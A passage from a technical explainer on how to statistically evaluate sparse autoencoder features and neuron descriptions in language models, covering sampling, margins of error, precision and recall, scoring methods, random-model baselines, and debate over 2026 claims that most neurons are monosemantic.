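Random sampling solves the first problem, but it is a poor way to find particular features. If 50 features in a million relate to deception, a random sample of 500 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them, so researchers who want these features have to search for them.

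### What to decide before drawing the sample

Researchers first need to define the population they will sample from. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The analysis excluded 168 "dead" features, which never fired on 100 million examples, and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. If 90% of the remaining 3,636 features passed some test, that would be 80% of the whole dictionary. Excluding features matters much more for the largest SAE from Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of its features were silent, so 90% of the remainder would be less than a third of the dictionary.

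Excluding dead features is reasonable for claims about ordinary text but harder to defend for claims about safety in rare situations, because a feature that does not fire on 10 million tokens may still fire in such a situation.

The next decision is which activations to show the raters. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if people look only at the inputs that activate them most. They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. This includes weak activations, but not in proportion to how often they occur. For example, a feature might have 80% of its activations in the lowest two intervals. If its description is right for 30% of the activations in each of those intervals and 90% in each of the other nine, the average over intervals is 79%, but the description is right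 for only 42% of all activations.

Raters should also not know whether they are looking at an SAE feature, a neuron or a control. Before rating begins, researchers should set the sample size, the passing score and the treatment of units that nobody can rate, because replacing difficult units with easier ones would raise the pass rate. Bricken and colleagues handled one such case well. In an automated test, Claude sometimes predicted the same activation for every token, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. They scored these cases as zero instead of dropping them.

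### Margins of error

If k of n randomly drawn features pass, the estimated share is p = k/n, with an approximate 95% margin of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 350 of 500 features pass, p is 70% and the margin is 4 points, so the true share is probably between 66% and 74%. The size of the dictionary barely affects the margin as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. Comparisons also need larger samples. With 500 features from each of two dictionaries, pass rates of 70% and 75% are too close to show that one dictionary is better, because the margin on the difference is about 5.5 points.

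The formula doesn't work when no sampled feature fails, because it gives a margin of zero. The 3/n rule from earlier applies instead. If none of 100 sampled features fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 features in a dictionary of a million.

When a population is small, a sample can cover a large part of it. *DUNE* (2026) splits individual neurons into more specific subunits. For three neurons in a small Gemma model, its automated evaluation sampled 8 of 24 subunits, 4 of 19 and 6 of 24. The paper shows every subunit it evaluated, which at least rules out a second round of selection. But even if all eight subunits in the first sample had passed, as many as six of the 24 could plausibly have failed.

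These margins cover only the chance variation from sampling features at random. They don't account for raters who are too generous, a biased choice of text or a vague passing criterion.

### How weighting can reverse the verdict

A simple random sample gives every feature the same weight, although some features fire thousands of times more often than others. In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features, 900 rare features each fire on one token in 10,000, and 100 common features each fire on one token in 100. Raters understand 90% of the rare features but only 20% of the common ones.

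| Weighting | Rare features | Common features | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature counts once | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 83% |
| Each firing counts once, per 10,000 tokens | 810 of 900 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 26% |
| Firings count by effect on the loss | 16,200 of 18,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 65% |

The last row assumes that each firing of a rare feature affects the model's loss 20 times as much as each firing of a common one. All three percentages are correct. The first describes the dictionary, the second describes the features active in ordinary text, and the third comes closest to the share of the model's performance that people understand. Even the third is approximate, because the effects of ablating features one at a time may not add up when features interact or when other parts of the model compensate for an ablated feature.

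Researchers who want the second figure should sample firings directly. If they instead rate 100 features drawn with equal probability and then weight each by how often it fires, about ten common features will determine nearly all of the result. Those 100 ratings are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each feature's weight.

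### Blinded ratings of features and neurons

After several detailed studies of individual features, Bricken and colleagues asked how interpretable the rest were. One of the co-authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample without knowing which units were SAE features and which were neurons. The rubric, with a maximum of 14, took account of:

- confidence in the explanation;
- how well the activations fitted it;
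- how well the tokens that the unit promotes fitted it;
- how specific it was.

Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, well above the 8 that the researchers considered "quite interpretable", though they call that threshold very subjective. High activations were more consistent with the explanation than low ones.

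This is much better evidence about the dictionary than its best-known features are. However, a median of 12 does not show how bad the lower half is. The 412 ratings also provide less information than ratings of 412 independent features would, because each unit contributed about 2.5 intervals on average. If scores from the same unit had a correlation of 0.5, the ratings would be equivalent to about 233 independent ones. Because there was only one rater, the ratings also don't show how far another person would have agreed.

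Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict 540 activations on new text, half of which was drawn from across the unit's activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features. In the second, Claude used the explanation to decide whether the unit promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

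Automation has since made it possible to cover entire dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to explain millions of features from several models, layers and SAE designs. Random samples are still useful for checking the automated judge. If the judge passes 80% of features, and people accept 85 of 100 randomly chosen passes and 20 of 100 randomly chosen failures, the corrected estimate of the share people would accept is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20%, or 72%. A high share would still not prove that the features reflect learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that models with random weights can get similar scores.

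### The 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and to score the explanations. Because it tested every neuron, its results have no sampling error across neurons, but they still depend on the texts used in the test and the scoring method.

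*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The score was usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A rarely active neuron often has few activations in random text, so the researchers also reported a "top-and-random" score on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. This mixture mainly tests whether an explanation distinguishes a neuron's strongest activations from inactivity, and gives much less weight to intermediate activations.

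Most scores were still low. In layer 10, neurons averaged 0.147 on the mixed test. The researchers also searched for new directions in that layer by repeatedly adjusting each one to raise its score, and these averaged 0.718. This shows that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe, but because the directions were optimised for the score, their average is not an estimate of a typical direction's score.

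Cammarata now summarises the 2023 result as about 1.7% of neurons being interpretable "by our most generous measure". This matches the earlier count of 5,203 neurons whose explanations captured more than half of the variation in their activity, which requires a correlation of about 0.71. When OpenAI announced the work, it reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about 0.3%. Raising the threshold from about 0.71 to 0.8 therefore cuts the share by a factor of about five. Explanations that passed could also be wrong, since a later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

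### *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped start the 2023 project, published a much more optimistic estimate. According to the Hindustan Times, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a neuron's "poles" as the positive and negative ends of its activity. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

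Cammarata argues that neurons which seem to mix unrelated things usually have a theme that people missed. The most famous example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. It also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, according to press accounts, while round shapes suppress it. In other cases, a neuron comes to respond to more things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and believes it explains most of what researchers had attributed to superposition.

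The case for InceptionV1 rests on a retraining experiment as well as on rereading old examples. In the original network, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99 to 100% of those neurons became interpretable. If so, much of the difficulty in interpreting that layer came from a poor architecture rather than a shortage of neurons.

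A neuron could mix unrelated things even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated contexts, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixture, even though there is only one neuron and no overlapping directions. This means evidence against superposition does not establish that neurons have single meanings.

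### Why the figures are not like for like

| | 2023 study | 2026 sample | 2026 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counts | A short explanation predicts enough of the activity | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

The first two columns describe the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from changes in the tools and the criterion, not from cleaner neurons. Sampling error is negligible by comparison, at about 4 points for 500 neurons.

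The 2023 test could fail a neuron with one clear meaning if GPT-4 described it badly or if its weak activations were hard to predict. It could also pass a neuron with two unrelated meanings if the explanation named both. Cammarata adds that automated tools can miss what a neuron does when they use only the preceding text. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

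The Qwen figure is also a share of poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons could have one main job at each pole, depending on whether the unclear poles belong to the same neurons. Some of those neurons might still have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole.

The newer model might also have cleaner neurons. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, but the 2023 study found that explanation scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. Better tools might explain the disagreement, but testing this would require applying the same method and criterion to models of several sizes.

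It is also hard to decide what counts as "one thing". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin. The list seems incoherent until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. But a broad enough label can easily unite a list after the fact, so "made in Italy" would count as a discovery only if it predicted which other products activate the neuron and which do not. The V-shape explanation meets this test better because it covers new objects and accounts for the effect of round ones.

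Cammarata is open about much of this. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and a long note explains that the percentages depend on:

- how far the rater goes into weak activations, which for the *Titanic* neuron include other voyages and steam engines;
- whether the cut-off is a percentile or a fraction of the strongest activation;
- the depth of the neuron in the network;
- whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

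When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these were "relatively small samples". Cammarata doubts that a single score is important, and restored one only because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. Cammarata thinks the important question is why things share a neuron. That is a fair priority for exploratory research, but the criterion needs to be fixed before anyone cites the 90% as a measurement.

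### Reactions and the problem of completeness

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Ball made a similar comparison, although Ball's essay says Cammarata "may well not be right". A review on the blog thezvi calls the work important but overstated, and says the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not like-for-like. It also quotes Cammarata's suggestion that researchers treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That may be a good way to study a network, but it makes a count of single-meaning neurons harder to interpret.

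Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was more sceptical, according to IBTimes UK. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought that its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples were still polysemantic.

Nanda also objects that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, which would be a problem even if the percentages were right. In an example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal this, because the danger comes from how later neurons use the combination.

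Arithmetic supports the concern about completeness. If a mechanism uses 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90% chance of being described correctly, the chance that all 20 descriptions are correct is 12%. In a network with a million poles, the 2 to 4% not yet understood would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain constrains the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. If so, the errors would not be independent, and the remaining gaps would become easier to fill. A random sample of single neurons can't settle this, so researchers would have to sample connected groups of neurons and check whether the descriptions jointly predict what each group does.

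## Testing whether a feature's description is true

A description such as "fires on legal text" can be wrong in two ways. The feature may fire on other text, or it may stay silent on some legal text. Two rates measure these errors:

precision = share of the feature's firings that occur on legal text

recall = share of legal text on which the feature fires

Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages, 90 of which are legal text. As a detector of legal text, it has 90% precision, but if the corpus contains 600 legal passages, its recall is only 15%. A researcher who reads only passages that activate the feature, as in the ratings of the bridge feature, can discover poor precision but not poor recall. Some papers treat the description, rather than the feature, as the detector, so what they call precision is called recall here, and vice versa.

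A description can also cover a feature's effect on the output, such as "makes the model write legal text". This needs a separate test, because a feature can activate on legal text without making the model more likely to write it.

### How 95% accuracy can mean 2% recall

Suppose a feature fires in one passage per 1,000. A judge who has only the description classifies 95% of the firing passages and 95% of the silent ones correctly. In 100,000 passages, this gives:

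| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge expects firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Judge expects silence | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The feature is active in only 95 of the 5,090 cases the judge marked positive. If the judge applied the description correctly, the feature has 95% precision and about 2% recall.

The judge would have to classify 99.9% of silent passages correctly for even half of its positive calls to be right. By the 3/n rule, showing this accuracy for one feature requires the judge to classify about 3,000 random silent passages without a mistake. Published tests use far fewer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, used up to 50 per feature, and a perfect result on 50 is compatible with an error rate as high as 6%. Pooling results across many features gives a tighter limit on their average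 error, but not on the error of any particular feature.

### Illusions from the strongest examples

Researchers often describe a unit after reading the passages that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be, using the final layer of BERT, an older Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

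Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction often share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the topic of the sentences furthest in a given direction differs between datasets.

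SAE features may be less prone to the illusion than those neurons, because they are mostly off while the neurons are active on nearly all inputs. But their top examples are unrepresentative too. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked descriptions of features in Gemma-2-2B, they found that the strongest activations often looked clean, while the weaker ones, which made up over 98% of the total, were much noisier.

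### What each scoring method misses

Automated scoring gives a description to a language model and tests how well the model can use it. The methods differ in the task they set:

| Method | Task for the language model | Main error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | Poor recall, when the test contains few silent look-alikes |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | Poor recall, when the silent passages are random, and the wrong token within a passage |
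| Fuzzing | Decide whether marked tokens fit the description | Poor recall in contexts where the right token appears but the feature is silent |
| Hard negatives | Classify silent passages that resemble firing ones | Poor precision |
| Written text | Write passages that should activate the feature | Poor precision |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives an example that shows the problem with simulation. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's 2023 scores used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

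Detection takes less compute than simulation, so researchers can test more passages, including ones with weak activations. This wider sample helps show when a feature also fires on text its description doesn't cover, since each of those firings counts as a miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recommends combining detection with fuzzing. A description that names the right token but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection.

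How researchers build the test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. The site cuts each activating passage so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over firing and silent passages. The language models that produced the published scores were right 83.8% of the time.

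Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counted them, regardless of their exact positions, was right 96.9% of the time. The language models showed no sign of having exploited the middle token, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it. A good control is to shuffle the descriptions among features. In Chen's separate simulation test on 49 features, with passages cut at random points, a commercial judge achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the descriptions clearly carried some information.

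Hard negatives, which are difficult passages that don't activate a feature, show when its description is too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that are similar to the ones that activate the feature but don't activate it. *Massive Activations* instead uses passages that don't activate the feature but do activate another feature with a similar direction. Researchers choose these passages to be difficult, so the error rate on them is not the error rate on ordinary text. To estimate recall in ordinary text, they need a random sample of the passages that fit the description.

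Another test is whether the feature fires on new passages that a language model writes from the description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) calls the success rate "generative accuracy". It measures recall on the kind of text the model writes, but a feature described as "legal text" could get a perfect score even if it also fires on recipes.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests for both errors with text written by a language model. For a feature that supposedly detects reasoning, the model writes text that contains the suspected surface pattern but no reasoning, and it paraphrases real reasoning to change the wording while preserving the meaning. If the feature fires on the text without reasoning but not on the paraphrases, it is probably detecting the wording.

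### How far to trust a score

Scores for individual features are unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of descriptions, the model that wrote them, the source of the text and the random draw of examples. These choices together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. Average scores were fairly stable, but with simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of a description changed.

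A description can also score low because the judge applies it poorly. In a study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, experienced researchers described 27 features after testing prompts and steering the model. The researchers' descriptions scored 58% on detection, compared with 85% for a standard automated method. For one feature, the automated description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human description that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions were more accurate but harder for the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply. The sample is small, but the results suggest that optimising descriptions for these scores may make them less complete.

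*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested precision and recall more directly. It randomly sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's 2023 study. For recall, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. For precision, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. Average recall was 64% and average precision was 50%. (The paper swaps the terms "precision" and "recall".) A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

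Part of the problem was vague language. More than 30% of the descriptions in the 2023 study contained "related to". The description "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. Its precision and recall depend on which reading is used, so researchers need to decide what a description covers before they test it.

### Absorption and sensitivity

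Some features have poor recall because of how SAEs are trained. Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a "maths" feature may fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, which has its own feature.

The training loss rewards an SAE for leaving its maths feature off on algebra text. Suppose the model represents maths and algebra as perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation on algebra text is their sum. An SAE could use two features, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could tilt the algebra feature halfway towards maths and use that feature alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty and uses one active feature instead of two. The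 tilt doesn't increase the loss on other text, because all algebra is maths.

If a maths feature does not fire on algebra, and algebra makes up 20% of maths text, the feature can have perfect precision but at most 80% recall. The model may still have detected maths in the algebra passages, but someone using the feature to monitor for maths would miss all of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without using descriptions, so a badly worded description could not lower a feature's score. They gave 15 passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

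Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, most fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) did not, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Poorly written passages did not seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know which passages had activated a feature, judged 79% of those that had not "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of those that had.

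These results exclude the 79% of sampled features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened passages. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more features that look clean but cover only part of their apparent concept.

### When many features share a description

Even an accurate description may not identify a particular feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features labelled by hand in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

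Many of these collisions may be harmless. The features came from many layers of two models, and a model may well carry information about plural nouns through several layers. They also came from circuits, many of which were for subject-verb agreement, so the same concepts were bound to recur. But ten features labelled "she" were all in the same part of one model. If they fire on different uses of "she", the shared label leaves out those differences.

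McCann proposes a discrimination score but has not yet computed it. For two similar features, a judge is given one text that activates only the first and another that activates only the second, and decides which text better fits the first feature's description. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, even if it did well on ordinary detection.

### Testing what a feature does to the output

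Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* mentions a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. To score a description of such an effect, researchers generate text with and without an intervention on the feature. They then use a language model to measure how much more probable the description is given the altered text than given the unaltered text. Comparisons between features need interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make almost any feature's effect easy to describe.

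This score does not test when the feature normally fires, and detection and fuzzing do not test its effects. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 automated descriptions and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of those 19 described a feature by its input pattern when its effect would have described it better. For one feature, a human description of its effect scored 55% on detection, while the automated description of its inputs scored 85.5%.

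A description of the inputs that activate a feature is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* swapped the activations of neurons whose descriptions matched a task, such as number neurons for comparing dates. On most tasks, this changed the model's answer about as often as swapping random neurons did. Swapping neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant tokens had much larger effects.

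Two recent methods let researchers check the results of interventions as they arrive without increasing the risk of a false positive. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tested whether ablating features in GPT-2 small affected the indirect object task. Six of 89 candidate features passed, and five of the six had published descriptions that fitted the task. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides running confidence intervals for the results of interventions on circuits and other explanations.

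The same statistics could test the recall of a description. A researcher starts with a score of 1 and draws random texts that fit the description, multiplying the score by 1.5 each time the feature fires and by 0.5 each time it doesn't. If recall is 50% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Eight firings in a row raise it to 25.6, so the researcher can stop there and conclude that recall is above 50%.

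### Goodfire's study of neuron descriptions

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), a companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper tests descriptions in several ways. It studies the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sends each token through only some of its many MLPs.

Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that descriptions of strong activations could cover most of what neurons contribute to the average prediction. It does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, since a neuron can be weakly active on one input and strongly active on another. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

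Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Counting modes depends less on how broad a label the rater accepts. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

AI research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one test, a judge model used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the original model undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible result in this test would lower it by 0.08, the simulation lowers it by about 0.058. This measure is more informative than a correlation because it gives more weight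 to errors that harm the model's predictions. But the 73% leaves out weak activations and any damage that even the best possible result would not undo.

A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify real triggers, but it doesn't show that a neuron fires on all text that fits its description, or only on such text.

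In the detection test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. If that accuracy applied equally to firing and silent passages, the judge's predictions that a neuron would fire would be right 37% of the time for a neuron that fires strongly in 3% of passages, and 2% of the time for one that does so in 0.1% of passages.

Random text also contains few near misses. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about Colorado, but its description is "US states". In 100,000 passages, 1,000 mention a state and 100 of those mention Colorado. The description is right about all 100 firing passages and 99.1% of the silent ones, so it would score well above 95%. Yet the neuron fires on only a tenth of the passages that fit the description. Testing it on passages about Utah and Texas would expose the mistake.

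Testing a description on random passages where a feature doesn't fire also doesn't reveal a rare second meaning. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of its firings, a description that omitted them would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy on passages where the neuron fires and none on passages where it doesn't.

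## Comparison with random models and random features

A description can accurately predict when a feature fires even if the model has learned nothing. Suppose a network with random weights always turns the word "papers" into the same vector. An SAE can learn a feature for that vector, and the description "the word 'papers'" could have perfect precision and recall, even though the feature would reflect only the input text.

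Researchers compare their results with a null model, a case that lacks whatever they claim to have found. A score supports a claim about a learned mechanism only if it is lower when there is no learned mechanism.

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations, and found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this study as a warning. The result came from testing many small areas without correcting for the number of tests. That correction doesn't help when an interpretability score is well above chance but no higher than a randomised network's. The paper therefore recommends comparisons with randomised networks, but calls passing them "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained model equally well.

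### What each null removes

A score can beat one null and fail to beat another, because nulls differ in what they take away:

| Null | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random model weights | Everything the model learned | The text, the architecture and the training of the SAE |
| Random feature directions | The SAE's learned directions | The trained model and a trained encoder |
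| Random activation patterns | Most of what the SAE learned about when each feature should fire | The trained model and a trained decoder |
| Shuffled directions | The match between when a feature fires and its direction | The trained model, the firing patterns and the set of directions |
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and a concept | The trained model and the SAE |

Of the two controls, only randomising the model's weights removes the model's own mechanism. If an SAE with random directions scores well on a trained model, the score may still depend on what the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate randomised models from randomised SAE components, because the two controls test different sources of apparent interpretability.

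A search through many features can find one that matches the labels by chance, and shuffling the labels tests for this. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two labelled groups, and the largest difference was 31.55. It repeated the search on 200 random shuffles of the labels, which accounts for the number of features searched. Across the shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This shows that the feature is associated with the labels, but not that the model uses it.

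### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the most basic null in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights;
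- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which give each token its starting vector;
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's starting vector with fresh random noise, so the same word never has a consistent vector.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored automated descriptions of them, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random models' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The control breaks the link between words and vectors, so the scores seem to depend more on that link than on training.

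An SAE might suit a random network because random weights can preserve sparse structure in their input. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the strengths z as sparse as before. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that passing word vectors through a random MLP made them easier to encode sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure from the text or add to it.

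Trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features of the trained Pythia-6.9B had high entropy and a high score, so they followed a describable pattern across many different tokens. In random models, features with higher entropy generally scored worse.

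The gap in scores was also wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. That fits a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers replying to the first version of the paper attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest to describe and predict. The discussion cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which the random model had many such features, for words like "span" and "file", and Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of its other features.

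Average scores could hide a real difference between trained and random models. In an invented example, 60% of a trained model's features fire on single tokens and score 0.90, and the other 40% score 0.75. In a random model, 90% fire on single tokens and score 0.90, and the other 10% score 0.55. The random model has the higher average, 0.865 against 0.84, although its more complex features are much worse. This explanation is convincing, and the entropy results support it. But it means that researchers can infer little about learned computation from an average score unless they report single-token features separately.

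### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues used the artificial data described in the first section. In the more realistic version, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. A feature counted as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true one.

These percentages count every true feature equally, although the most common feature fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about three in a million. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the 7 to 9% would account for 50 to 59% of all firings, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. The missed features are therefore mostly rare, but missing them is still a serious weakness if the behaviour of interest is rare.

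The true features in this experiment fired independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features in *SynthSAEBench*. They describe it as a lower-bound test, since a design that fails on data built from sparse directions is unlikely to work on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this data with 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. All four explained at least 77% of the variance.

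TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it remained competitive with the fully trained one.

### SAEs with frozen components

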